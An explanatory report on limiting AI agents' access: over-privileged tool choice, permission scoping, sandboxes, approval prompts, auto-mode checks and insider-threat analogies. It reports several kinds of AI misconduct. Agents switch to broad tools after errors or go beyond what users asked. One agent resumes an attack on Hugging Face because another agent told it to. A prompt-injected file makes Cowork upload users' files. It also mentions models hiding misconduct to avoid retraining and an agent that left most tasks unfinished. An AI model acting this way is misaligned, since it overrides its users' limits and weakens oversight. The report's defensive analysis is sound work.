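Trimming permissions would matter less if agents avoided using powerful ones they didn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools that can each complete it, three with modest permissions and three with much broader ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A modest tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and log, while a broad tool writes directly to the employee database. The first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

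The researchers counted how often an agent used a broad tool within five turns without first trying all three modest ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made agents less restrained. In 5 scenarios, GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool. In 13, it turned to one after a single modest tool had failed, and in 35, after two had failed.

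In October 2026 a second team, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, reran the scenarios on eight models. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they found that the original measure misses many unnecessary uses of broad tools. Kimi K2.5 turned to a broad tool too early in 18.0% of the scenarios, but it used one at some point in 87.3%. In most of those cases it had tried each modest tool once, and trying again would have worked.

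The scenarios also exaggerate the problem, because in ordinary work most calls succeed the first time. When nothing failed, two Qwen models used a broad tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of the scenarios. The exact rates are also unreliable, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Both teams tested models older than today's leading ones. Their results are good evidence that agents can choose more powerful tools than they need, especially after an error, but they don't show how often current agents do so.

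The second team also labelled each tool with its privilege level. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved early use of broad tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often tried narrower tools first and then used a broad one anyway, so the share of scenarios it completed without any broad tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level, that share reached 51.1%, the largest gain for any model.

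An agent that avoids broad tools can leave work unfinished. Without the extra instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each modest tool once and then reported the errors. Most owners would prefer that to an agent that bypasses the personnel system, but they would still need someone to finish the work.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose tools with only the access a task needs. Yang and colleagues applied such training to two small models. It cut Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice did better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. A firm can avoid the problem more simply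 by not giving the model a broad tool where a narrower one is enough.

### Fitting permissions to the task

Leaving out unneeded tools is easy when the work is always the same. For a general assistant, something has to work out what each new task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model can do this from a task's description. The test used an invented company with six departments, 600 task descriptions and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

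Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions for every task, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Also removing the permissions that the model predicted the task wouldn't need raised the reduction to 84.4%. By a rough calculation from Noyan's figures, perfect predictions could have removed at most about 86%, because the tasks needed some access.

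But the measure also counts removing permissions that a task needed as a success, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With both limits in place, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a necessary permission, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

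If the accounts assistant handled 500 invoices a month with an error rate of 23%, 115 would stop until someone helped. At three minutes each, helping would take nearly six hours a month. The owner can avoid most of this work because paying invoices is predictable, so he can write one list of permissions and reuse it. The predictions should add little delay. Noyan didn't time them, but cites benchmarks in which Haiku begins to answer in 0.6 to 1.0 seconds and smaller models take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Waiting for a person to supply a missing permission would usually take far longer.

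An outsider can also attack the prediction by influencing the task description, which can lead the model to grant too much. As a second defence, Noyan wrote rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and sending web requests. The rules made no difference while the predictions worked. Without the predictions, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics.

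The rules removed one permission in advance whenever a department had both permissions in a pair, even if the task needed only one. Of the 57 tasks this blocked, 56 would never have used both. A rule that acts only when an agent tries to use the second permission should let those 56 through, though Noyan has not tested such a rule.

### Checking each call

Checking a tool call at the moment of use requires knowing what the tool will do, and the tool's description may be inaccurate. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as only writing a file but also records the size of what it writes in a usage log. The paper's system analyses a tool's code in advance and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. When the model requests a call, software on the user's side compares that list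 with the user's policy and allows, restricts or refuses the call.

Code analysis alone would reject too many harmless calls. A tool that takes a file's location as an input could write anywhere, so a policy that permits writing only in the project folder would always block it. The system therefore requires the tool's developer to put a small sandbox around each such operation. The sandbox checks the actual location when the call runs and can allow the call if the location is harmless.

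Even accurate descriptions would not prevent every leak. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a settings file containing a secret key into a new project and then publish the project. Each step was ordinary, but together they exposed the key. Blocking network access would have prevented the leak, but the researchers expect users to turn off such a broad restriction as soon as it gets in their way.

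They tried a prototype on one real tool server, where it correctly confirmed which operations had sandboxes and found others that had none. A test on one server can't establish how often the system would refuse legitimate calls or how much it would slow an agent down. The approach also depends on developers adding the sandboxes and on someone writing the right policy. The accounts assistant can use a simpler check, because its payment software can refuse any payment whose recipient is missing from the supplier records or whose amount would exceed the monthly cap.

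## Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

Once a firm has chosen an agent's permissions, it has to enforce them. In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from containing what it can do. The owner of the small firm supervises the accounts assistant when he reads a prepared payment before releasing it, and contains the assistant when he gives it a bank login that can't release payments.

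A supervisor can consider facts that no rule covers. The owner may know, for instance, that a supplier went out of business last week. But supervision works only while he pays attention. A barrier applies the same limit to every request, whatever the model has read. However, it doesn't stop harmful or mistaken actions within that limit, so an assistant that can only prepare payments can still prepare the wrong one.

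### What each barrier stops

A process sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a running program and any programs it starts. Commands the agent runs can then open only certain files and connections, even if an outsider has fooled the model. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the protection is incomplete if the agent can also use a helper tool or a communication channel outside the sandbox. If the accounts assistant does its calculations in a sandbox but sends database commands through a separate tool, the sandbox doesn't protect the orders.

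Programs in process sandboxes still share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. Containers, which give a group of programs its own view of the machine, share it too. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a flaw in the kernel therefore affects every container running on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that took full control of it would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines take longer to start, and they don't protect anything the user shares with them.

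File-system boundaries determine which folders the agent can open and what it can do there. Claude Cowork can open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting. The last option presumably wouldn't stop the agent from overwriting a file with nonsense. Such boundaries are hard to draw on a personal computer. In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the programmer Alpert (2025) complains that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank account and the stored keys, because people do all their work under one user account. She prefers to run agents in virtual machines or in the cloud.

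Network limits usually block every outgoing connection except those to a list of approved addresses. They stop an agent that has been tricked from sending data to an unapproved website or downloading malware from one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent without network limits could send out any secret it can read, and one without file limits could tamper with the system until it regained network access.

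A firm can also keep credentials out of the agent's environment. In the design of *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that relays the agent's requests, inserts the real credential when a request goes to an approved destination and removes it from any reply. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but the agent can still misuse it through the proxy. Anthropic reduced that risk in the web version of Claude Code, where the proxy checks that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of a project before adding the credential. None of this helps if someone has left another credential in a file, as Crane had with the Railway token.

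### Three products for different users

Anthropic combined these barriers differently in three products. The table describes them as of May 2026.

| Product | Typical user | What the agent's code can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anyone using the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing |
| Claude Code | A software developer | The developer's own machine, within a sandbox | Commands that need to go beyond the sandbox |
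| Claude Cowork | An office worker | A virtual machine and the folder the user chose | Which folder to share |

Claude.ai runs code in a container that disappears at the end of the session. The code never touches the user's computer, so Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. The agent can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's files or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

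A coding agent with such narrow access would be of limited use, because developers want it to change their files and run their programs. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Code with permission to read freely, but it had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The company reasoned that developers can read commands and already install software from strangers several times a week. Within weeks it found that users were paying less attention to the approval prompts, so it added a sandbox in which the agent can write within the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. The agent can still read outside that folder, so keeping private files private depends largely on the network limit.

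Office workers can't be expected to judge a line of code that deletes files, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of approval prompts. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. Claude Code does have a component that can grant exceptions, and a tired user or persuasive injected text can cause it to run a command outside the sandbox.

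Anthropic later moved part of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The loop that calls the model now runs outside, because the agent couldn't explain the problem if the machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic judged the effect on security minimal. It also moved out the connectors that users install on their own computers, partly because some of them have to work with other local programs. The virtual machine no longer isolates those connectors, so an administrator has to decide which ones to allow.

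Anthropic's general advice is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. That ability can also vary with the action. The owner of the small firm can tell whether a payment looks right, but he may not understand a database command, so it makes sense for him to approve payments and rely on a read-only account for the database.

### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97%. Both figures come from the company's usage data. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users do sometimes push back, since they reject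 39% of the plans Claude presents. But users may reject a safe plan just because they want the work done another way.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers with their own files at risk. They might have refused more often on their own projects, but probably not often enough to make permission prompts a dependable safeguard.

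According to the same announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt may name the script to be run without showing the harmful step inside it.

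The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own staff's use of Claude Code. The reduction may not be the same for customers with different projects, and the figure doesn't measure accidents. Fewer prompts could still make people more careful. A session with 100 prompts would have 16 instead, so the user would see only about as many as the testers saw early in a session, when they did better. But even then, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

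In auto mode, a second model now handles most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the tool calls, where an outsider could have planted instructions. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flags. Adding the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

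That 17% is the share of "overeager" actions that auto mode misses; Anthropic says it catches the other 83%. An action is overeager when an agent, trying to help, goes further than its user wanted. The test contained only 52 such actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

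In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. These commands were different from those in the first test and more obviously harmful, so the result doesn't show that auto mode had improved. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding an inattentive person to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

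Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions, but only those that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the gap could have causes other than the approvals.

The company produced or paid for nearly all these figures, and it sells a product that people use more when it interrupts them less. But it also published results that count against it, including the 17%, and warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

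### An independent test with everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested human approval with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Participants who saw only the actions an automatic check referred to them blocked 54%. The check had referred all seven, so a participant had approved each one that went through in this group.

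The third group wrote rules in advance that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private data to "allow", "ask" or "never". The group blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't test this. Some of the group also joined later and were not randomly assigned.

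People did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's experiment, where about one tester in seven refused. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third deserved a refusal, which probably kept participants alert, whereas in ordinary work a harmful request may come once in thousands. The studies also set different standards, since some of the unnecessary actions in Yan's study, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, would do little harm.

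### An approved destination is a permission

Cowork's network limits allowed it to contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't run without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated that a malicious file could cause the agent to send a user's other files to an outsider's account at that service. The attack didn't break out of the virtual machine, and the network limits let the data through because the destination was approved. The demonstration also worked with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

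Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to do anything the agent could do at that address. The service could receive files for any customer, so approving it let the agent upload files to strangers. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that belong to the user's own session.

The same problem arises with any service where outsiders can open accounts, such as a file-sharing site or a code host. OpenAI's sandboxes in July also had an approved connection to an internal package service that could do more than anyone intended. Before approving an address, a firm should find out what the service accepts, whose account would receive it, and whether the service can forward requests elsewhere. A rule that lets the accounts assistant connect to the bank's address would be too broad, because a fraudster may have an account at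 the same bank. The firm should allow the assistant only to prepare payments to suppliers in the firm's records, using the firm's own login.

### New parts and blind spots

The hypervisors and other standard isolation software in Anthropic's products held up, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself let the files out. Claude Code had a similar weakness in new code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a downloaded project take effect before the user had said whether they trusted it. Anthropic concludes that the parts a company builds itself are often the weakest, because attackers have spent years testing the standard ones.

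This is one company's experience, but the reasoning applies to others. The new parts also had a harder job. A hypervisor only has to keep two machines apart, whereas Anthropic's proxy had to define what this product should be able to send and to whom. A firm has to write such a rule itself, but it can keep its rules short, enforce them with established software, and focus its testing on the parts it wrote.

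Isolation also makes it harder for security teams to monitor an agent. Companies often install software on their laptops that looks for signs of an intrusion. Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A security team might therefore not find out until the next day that an agent had been copying files into the wrong folder.

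Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, wrote with five counterparts in other countries, recommends isolating agents and denying them write access to logs. Someone also has to read the logs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

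### Should a person always approve?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about human approval. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security for a programme at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable", according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He argued that his department no longer has the staff or contractors for it, so agents should do the work and then report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, replied that a person must always be in the loop, MeriTalk reports. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the giver remains responsible for what happens.

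Rojas would in effect replace human supervision of agents with containment and monitoring. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges. He would let an agent run unsupervised only where the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and separated its internal systems from the outside.

FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* describes a similar argument among officials in May. Ankur Saini of the Department of Transportation said that people would have to get out of the loop for some uses, and mentioned the roughly 500,000 inspections that one of the department's agencies handles each year. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would never take the human out.

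The cost of human approval depends on which steps need it. If someone spent three minutes approving one decision for each of 500,000 inspections a year, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time employees. If an agent took 20 actions per inspection and each needed its own three-minute approval, the work would take about 280 employees. A department could reasonably agree to pay for the 14 employees but not the 280.

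Agencies don't have enough staff to review everything, but that doesn't make it safe to review nothing. Rojas's position is sound only as far as his department's barriers work, and barriers don't block wrong decisions that are permitted. If an agent may send document requests to trucking companies, a sandbox won't detect a request sent to the wrong company. Monitoring might, and an apology would probably repair the damage. A permitted action that closed a legitimate business would be much harder to undo.

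Phogat is right that responsibility stays with the agency, but the agency can't meet that responsibility just by putting a person in the loop, since the testers who approved dangerous commands were in the loop too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of automation wears down the skills overseers need. A bookkeeper who spends three years only approving an agent's work may become worse at spotting a false invoice. They propose designing agents around the needs of their overseers rather than giving up on human oversight.

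### When approval helps

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, when the person deciding is able to judge them. Reviewers stay attentive when requests are rare, and a firm doesn't need to interrupt work to approve changes that are easy to undo, since it can correct the bad ones later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* therefore recommends that agents keep checkpoints, so that a developer doesn't have to catch every problem in advance.

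How well the approver can judge an action depends partly on what he sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to pay £1,840 to an account looks the same whether the account number has been in the records for years or arrived yesterday in a stranger's email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the action can be undone.

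The owner of the small firm would then no longer look at all 500 payments a month. Within the limits already set, the software could release small payments to established suppliers. The owner would decide on larger payments and on the perhaps three requests a month to change a supplier's bank details. For each of those requests, the software would show him the old account number, the new one and the message requesting the change. He would still need to phone the supplier on a number he already had, because a good forgery would look right on the screen.

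## How access is limited for people, and what carries over to AI systems

Suppose that before the small firm had an accounts assistant, a bookkeeper did the same work. The owner could not sandbox a person, so he hired someone whose former employer vouched for her and limited what she could do at the bank. Organisations that guard large sums or state secrets combine vetting and access limits more formally, and security advisers now want to extend much of this arrangement to AI agents.

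### The usual controls on employees

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, and many companies also use parts of it. It covers most of the measures organisations take to manage people with dangerous access.

Every employee has her own account, so each log entry can be traced to one person. Her role then determines what the account may do. The bookkeeper would get the "accounts staff" permissions, which cover everything someone in that job might need over a year. According to Computer Weekly's *A new frontier*, the systems that manage such accounts rely on identities being known and fairly stable, and they make their decisions when people log in.

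Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody can complete a fraud alone. For example, the bookkeeper prepares payments and the owner releases them. The catalogue also tells organisations to keep the people who grant access away from the audit records, because someone with both jobs could give herself access and delete the evidence. A two-person rule, which the catalogue calls "dual authorization", is stricter because two authorised people have to approve the same action before it can happen. The catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

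Other controls concern the person. The employer screens her before giving her access, and again later if the job is sensitive. Many employers also start her on probation, when a manager watches her work closely and can easily let her go. Auditors review what she did. If she breaks the rules, the employer can discipline or dismiss her. When an employee leaves, the catalogue requires the employer to disable her access within a set time. Theft or espionage can also lead to prosecution.

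### What a security clearance judges

US officials decide who may hold a security clearance using the government's adjudicative guidelines, which took effect in 2017. The guidelines list 13 areas of concern, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Officials weigh these together, an approach called the "whole-person concept", and consider how serious and how recent any problem was. They must resolve doubts in favour of national security, which in practice means refusing the clearance.

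A clearance is a judgment of a person's disposition, based on their history and circumstances. These don't limit what the person can do, but they may affect what the person chooses to do. Debt, for example, may make a bribe harder to refuse.

However, a clearance alone doesn't entitle the holder to see any particular file. The holder also needs a reason to see the information, known as "need to know", and has to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The government keeps these limits partly because its judgments of people can be wrong. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for about nine years before his arrest in 1994, and passed two polygraph tests during that time. The need-to-know rule also did little to stop him, because his job gave him a legitimate reason to see much of what he sold.

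### Which controls carry over

| Control | How it works with people | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | A log entry points to one person | Carries over, but copies and very short-lived agents need new rules |
| Roles | Access covers a whole job | Software can grant access for each task instead |
| Separation of duties | Nobody completes a sensitive process alone | Carries over if no agent can use another's access or change its own |
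| Two-person rule | A second person catches the first one's mistakes | Weak when both reviewers are copies of one model |
| Screening and clearances | History, finances and allegiance help to predict conduct | Developers and firms have to rely on tests of behaviour |
| Probation | A manager watches months of real work | Quicker in a replica, but a new model needs a new trial |
| Audit | Reviewers check records of past work | Logs can be fuller, but someone still has to read them |
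| Dismissal | The employer closes the account and hires someone else | Closing access is quick, but a restarted agent is the same "employee" |
| Prosecution | Fear of punishment discourages wrongdoing | Fails for the agent, though it still works on people who deploy it |

It is easier to fit access to each task for an AI agent than for an employee. Noyan argues that organisations settled for role-based permissions because nobody could write new ones every time a clerk changed tasks. An agent's tasks arrive as text, which software can read before granting access. Some companies already give administrators powerful access for an hour at a time, on request, so the contrast is slightly weaker than this suggests. But making such a request 40 times a day would soon frustrate a bookkeeper, while it would only delay an agent. The difficulty is predicting what access each task needs, which Noyan's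 own system often got wrong.

An AI assistant is also easier to test than a person. A bookkeeper who handles 500 payments a month makes 1,500 in a three-month probation. If she makes a certain serious mistake once in 1,000 payments, the owner has about a 78% chance of seeing it at least once. To test the assistant, he could build a replica of the mailbox, the database and the bank, fill it with invented suppliers, and run 15,000 payments before any real money was at stake. A mistake made at the same rate would almost certainly appear. He could also present one forged invoice in 200 slightly different versions, each time to an assistant with no memory of the others, whereas the bookkeeper would become suspicious after the first few.

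The replica will leave out any fraud that nobody thought of. A model may also behave differently if the replica looks artificial, just as a new employee may behave better during probation than afterwards. The result applies only to the model that was tested. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and access stays the same. If the software company replaces the model behind the accounts assistant, the test result no longer applies, but the new model keeps the old one's access, as if a new bookkeeper were using the previous one's login.

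### Two reviewers who make the same mistakes

A two-person rule works because two people seldom overlook the same thing. Suppose each reviewer misses a fraction m of the bad payments, and that r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is then

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. That rises to 8.2% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8. If they always miss the same payments, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

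Two copies of one model are likely to make highly correlated mistakes because they learned from the same data, so a forged invoice that fools one will often fool the other. Giving them different instructions may help, for example by having one copy compare only account numbers. People's mistakes are correlated too, especially when the second reviewer signs because the first one did, but an organisation can usually find two people who learned the job differently.

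Copies of an AI system could also cooperate to get around a two-person rule. At OpenAI in July, an agent that had paused before attacking Hugging Face went ahead after another agent told it to. Under that rule, this would have counted as two reviewers agreeing.

A better second reviewer would be a model from another developer, ordinary software with a fixed rule, or a person who isn't tired. The reviewer can be less capable than the agent if its job is narrow. Noyan's model had 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. It roughly matched Claude Haiku 4.5 at predicting which permissions a task needed, scoring 0.881 to Haiku's 0.886 on a measure that accounts for both unnecessary and missing permissions. This result covers only one task at an invented company, so it doesn't show that a small model could judge whether an invoice is genuine.

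Separation of duties carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the second party's judgment in the same way. If the assistant's login can't release payments, the assistant can't release them, even if a copy of the same model would have agreed to. The separation fails if one agent can obtain the other's login. Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) reports that SailPoint, which sells identity software, expects companies to stop agents from changing their own permissions, switching off security monitoring or approving an increase in access. Human administrators have long faced similar restrictions for the same reason.

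### Why punishment doesn't deter an agent

Deterrence works before anyone has done anything wrong. A bookkeeper who considers stealing £50,000 knows they could go to prison and never work in accounts again. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, and a court can't imprison it.

Training a model away from bad behaviour could be seen as punishment, but it is closer to education than to deterrence because it changes what the model tends to do in future. Even if a model did act to avoid retraining or shutdown, the threat might lead it to hide its misconduct rather than stop. People under threat do that too, but a developer might be able to train a model to care less about the threat, whereas an employer can't make an employee care less about prison.

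Dismissal also carries over only partly to AI agents. An owner can cut off every copy of an agent within minutes if he knows which credentials it holds. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, warns of "orphaned" identities that remain after an organisation has retired an agent. An owner who dismisses a bookkeeper can hire one with different habits, but an agent restarted with the same model and instructions will have the same habits as before.

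Punishment can still influence the people who choose an agent's permissions. SailPoint's chief executive, Mark McClain, says "agent accountability is enterprise responsibility", and a director who might lose his job over a deleted database has a reason to ask who can delete it. Deterrence therefore works indirectly, since it can improve the limits around an agent without affecting what the agent does within them.

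### Speed, numbers and strangers' instructions

An agent can do more damage than an employee before anyone reacts. A bookkeeper deleting orders by hand would probably notice something odd after the first few, and a passing colleague might notice too. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that the speed, scale and capacity of agents can far exceed those of people. Permissions that were acceptable only because an employee used them slowly may therefore be too risky to give an agent.

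There can also be far more agents than employees. SailPoint reports 45 machine identities for every human one, and says 22% of machine identities belong to agents. If both figures describe the same accounts, that is about ten agent accounts per person. Even a tenth as many would mean about one agent for every employee, and no manager could get to know them all. SailPoint also found that 79% of enterprises had agents in production, while only 2% had identity controls designed for them. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because SailPoint sells such controls and the 2% depends heavily on what it counts as designed for agents.

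Copies of one assistant also share its weaknesses, whereas a fraudster has to find out separately what fools each bookkeeper.

Forged invoices can fool bookkeepers too. But a bookkeeper knows that a supplier is not her employer, and she wouldn't obey a line in an invoice telling her to ignore her usual instructions. Models have become much harder to fool in this way, but nobody has shown that they distinguish their owner's instructions from a stranger's as reliably as a bookkeeper does.

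### Agents as insiders

Security teams use the term "insider threat" for employees with legitimate access who harm their employer. AI agents are comparable because they also start inside the organisation with valid credentials. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) takes a similar view of agents that depart from their instructions. As National Law Review explains, a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a "control incident". The examples in *Key Practices* include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders, both familiar to people who investigate employees.

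The definitions of insider threat and control incident treat deception differently. NIST's older catalogue counts people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly" as insider threats, which includes a clerk who pays a forged invoice. The definition of a control incident excludes an agent that pays the invoice because of an instruction planted in it. A firm that wants to extend its insider programme to agents should use NIST's broader definition, because narrower payment rights would help in both cases.

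Insider programmes also look for warning signs in people's lives, such as sudden debts or a bitter dispute with a manager. Agents have no comparable signs, so security teams have to look at their behaviour instead. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends investigating an agent that starts to act outside its intended scope, as one would an employee who behaves unusually. This works only if someone has written down the intended scope, which is easier for an assistant that pays invoices than for one that does whatever its user asks.

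### The parity claim

A simple rule would be to give an AI system the access that a person in the same job would get. Organisations already know what access their bookkeepers need, for example, and an agent with much less couldn't do the work. According to *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, agents often have more access than the people they support, so the rule would also be an improvement in some places.

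That article instead recommends approving agents with the same scrutiny as privileged users. Each agent should have an owner, a purpose, limits on its access and a retirement date. A firm can apply equal scrutiny and still decide that an agent should get less access than a privileged user.

Giving an agent the same access as the person it acts for can be too generous, because the person's access partly reflects controls that don't carry over. The bookkeeper can read every order because the owner trusts her discretion, knows where she lives, and expects fear of prosecution to deter her from misusing them. He also gave her more access than she needs on most days, to avoid having to keep changing her permissions. An agent with her permissions would have the same excess access, but the owner's reasons for tolerating it wouldn't apply. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need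 for autonomous AI* gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them needs to read only that one, even though it acts for the specialist.

Parity can also be too strict. Suppose the firm grows to 400 employees and the owner wants to check the payroll for errors. He might not let a temporary bookkeeper see everyone's salary, because she would remember what her colleagues earn. An agent could compare the salaries in a sandbox without network access and return only the employee numbers of people whose pay needs checking. The owner could then delete the sandbox and its logs. The agent could safely have more access than the bookkeeper, but only if the model also runs inside the sandbox or the company that hosts it keeps no copy of the data. An agent could also have more access for tasks on which the owner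 has tested it thousands of times, because he would have better evidence about it than about most new employees.

The access an owner would give a person is a sensible upper limit to start from for an AI system. The owner should give the system less wherever that access is safe for a person because people can be deterred, work slowly or have ordinary common sense. The owner should give it more only where they can name the danger that made them refuse a person the extra access, and show that containing the system removes that danger.

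### An agent acting for a customer

Parity is hardest to apply when an agent works for someone outside the organisation. Suppose a bank's customer asks an agent to pay her household bills. The person "in the same job" could be the customer herself, who is allowed to empty the account, or a helper, such as a relative she has authorised to pay bills but not to take out a loan.

The helper is the better comparison for an agent that pays bills, because neither needs access to the rest of the account. But when a customer gives the agent her own password, the bank can't tell the agent from her, so it has to let the agent do everything she is allowed to do. NIST says this sharing has quickly become common. It also says that companies have little or no control over the identities of their customers' agents, which makes the problem harder than it is with employees.

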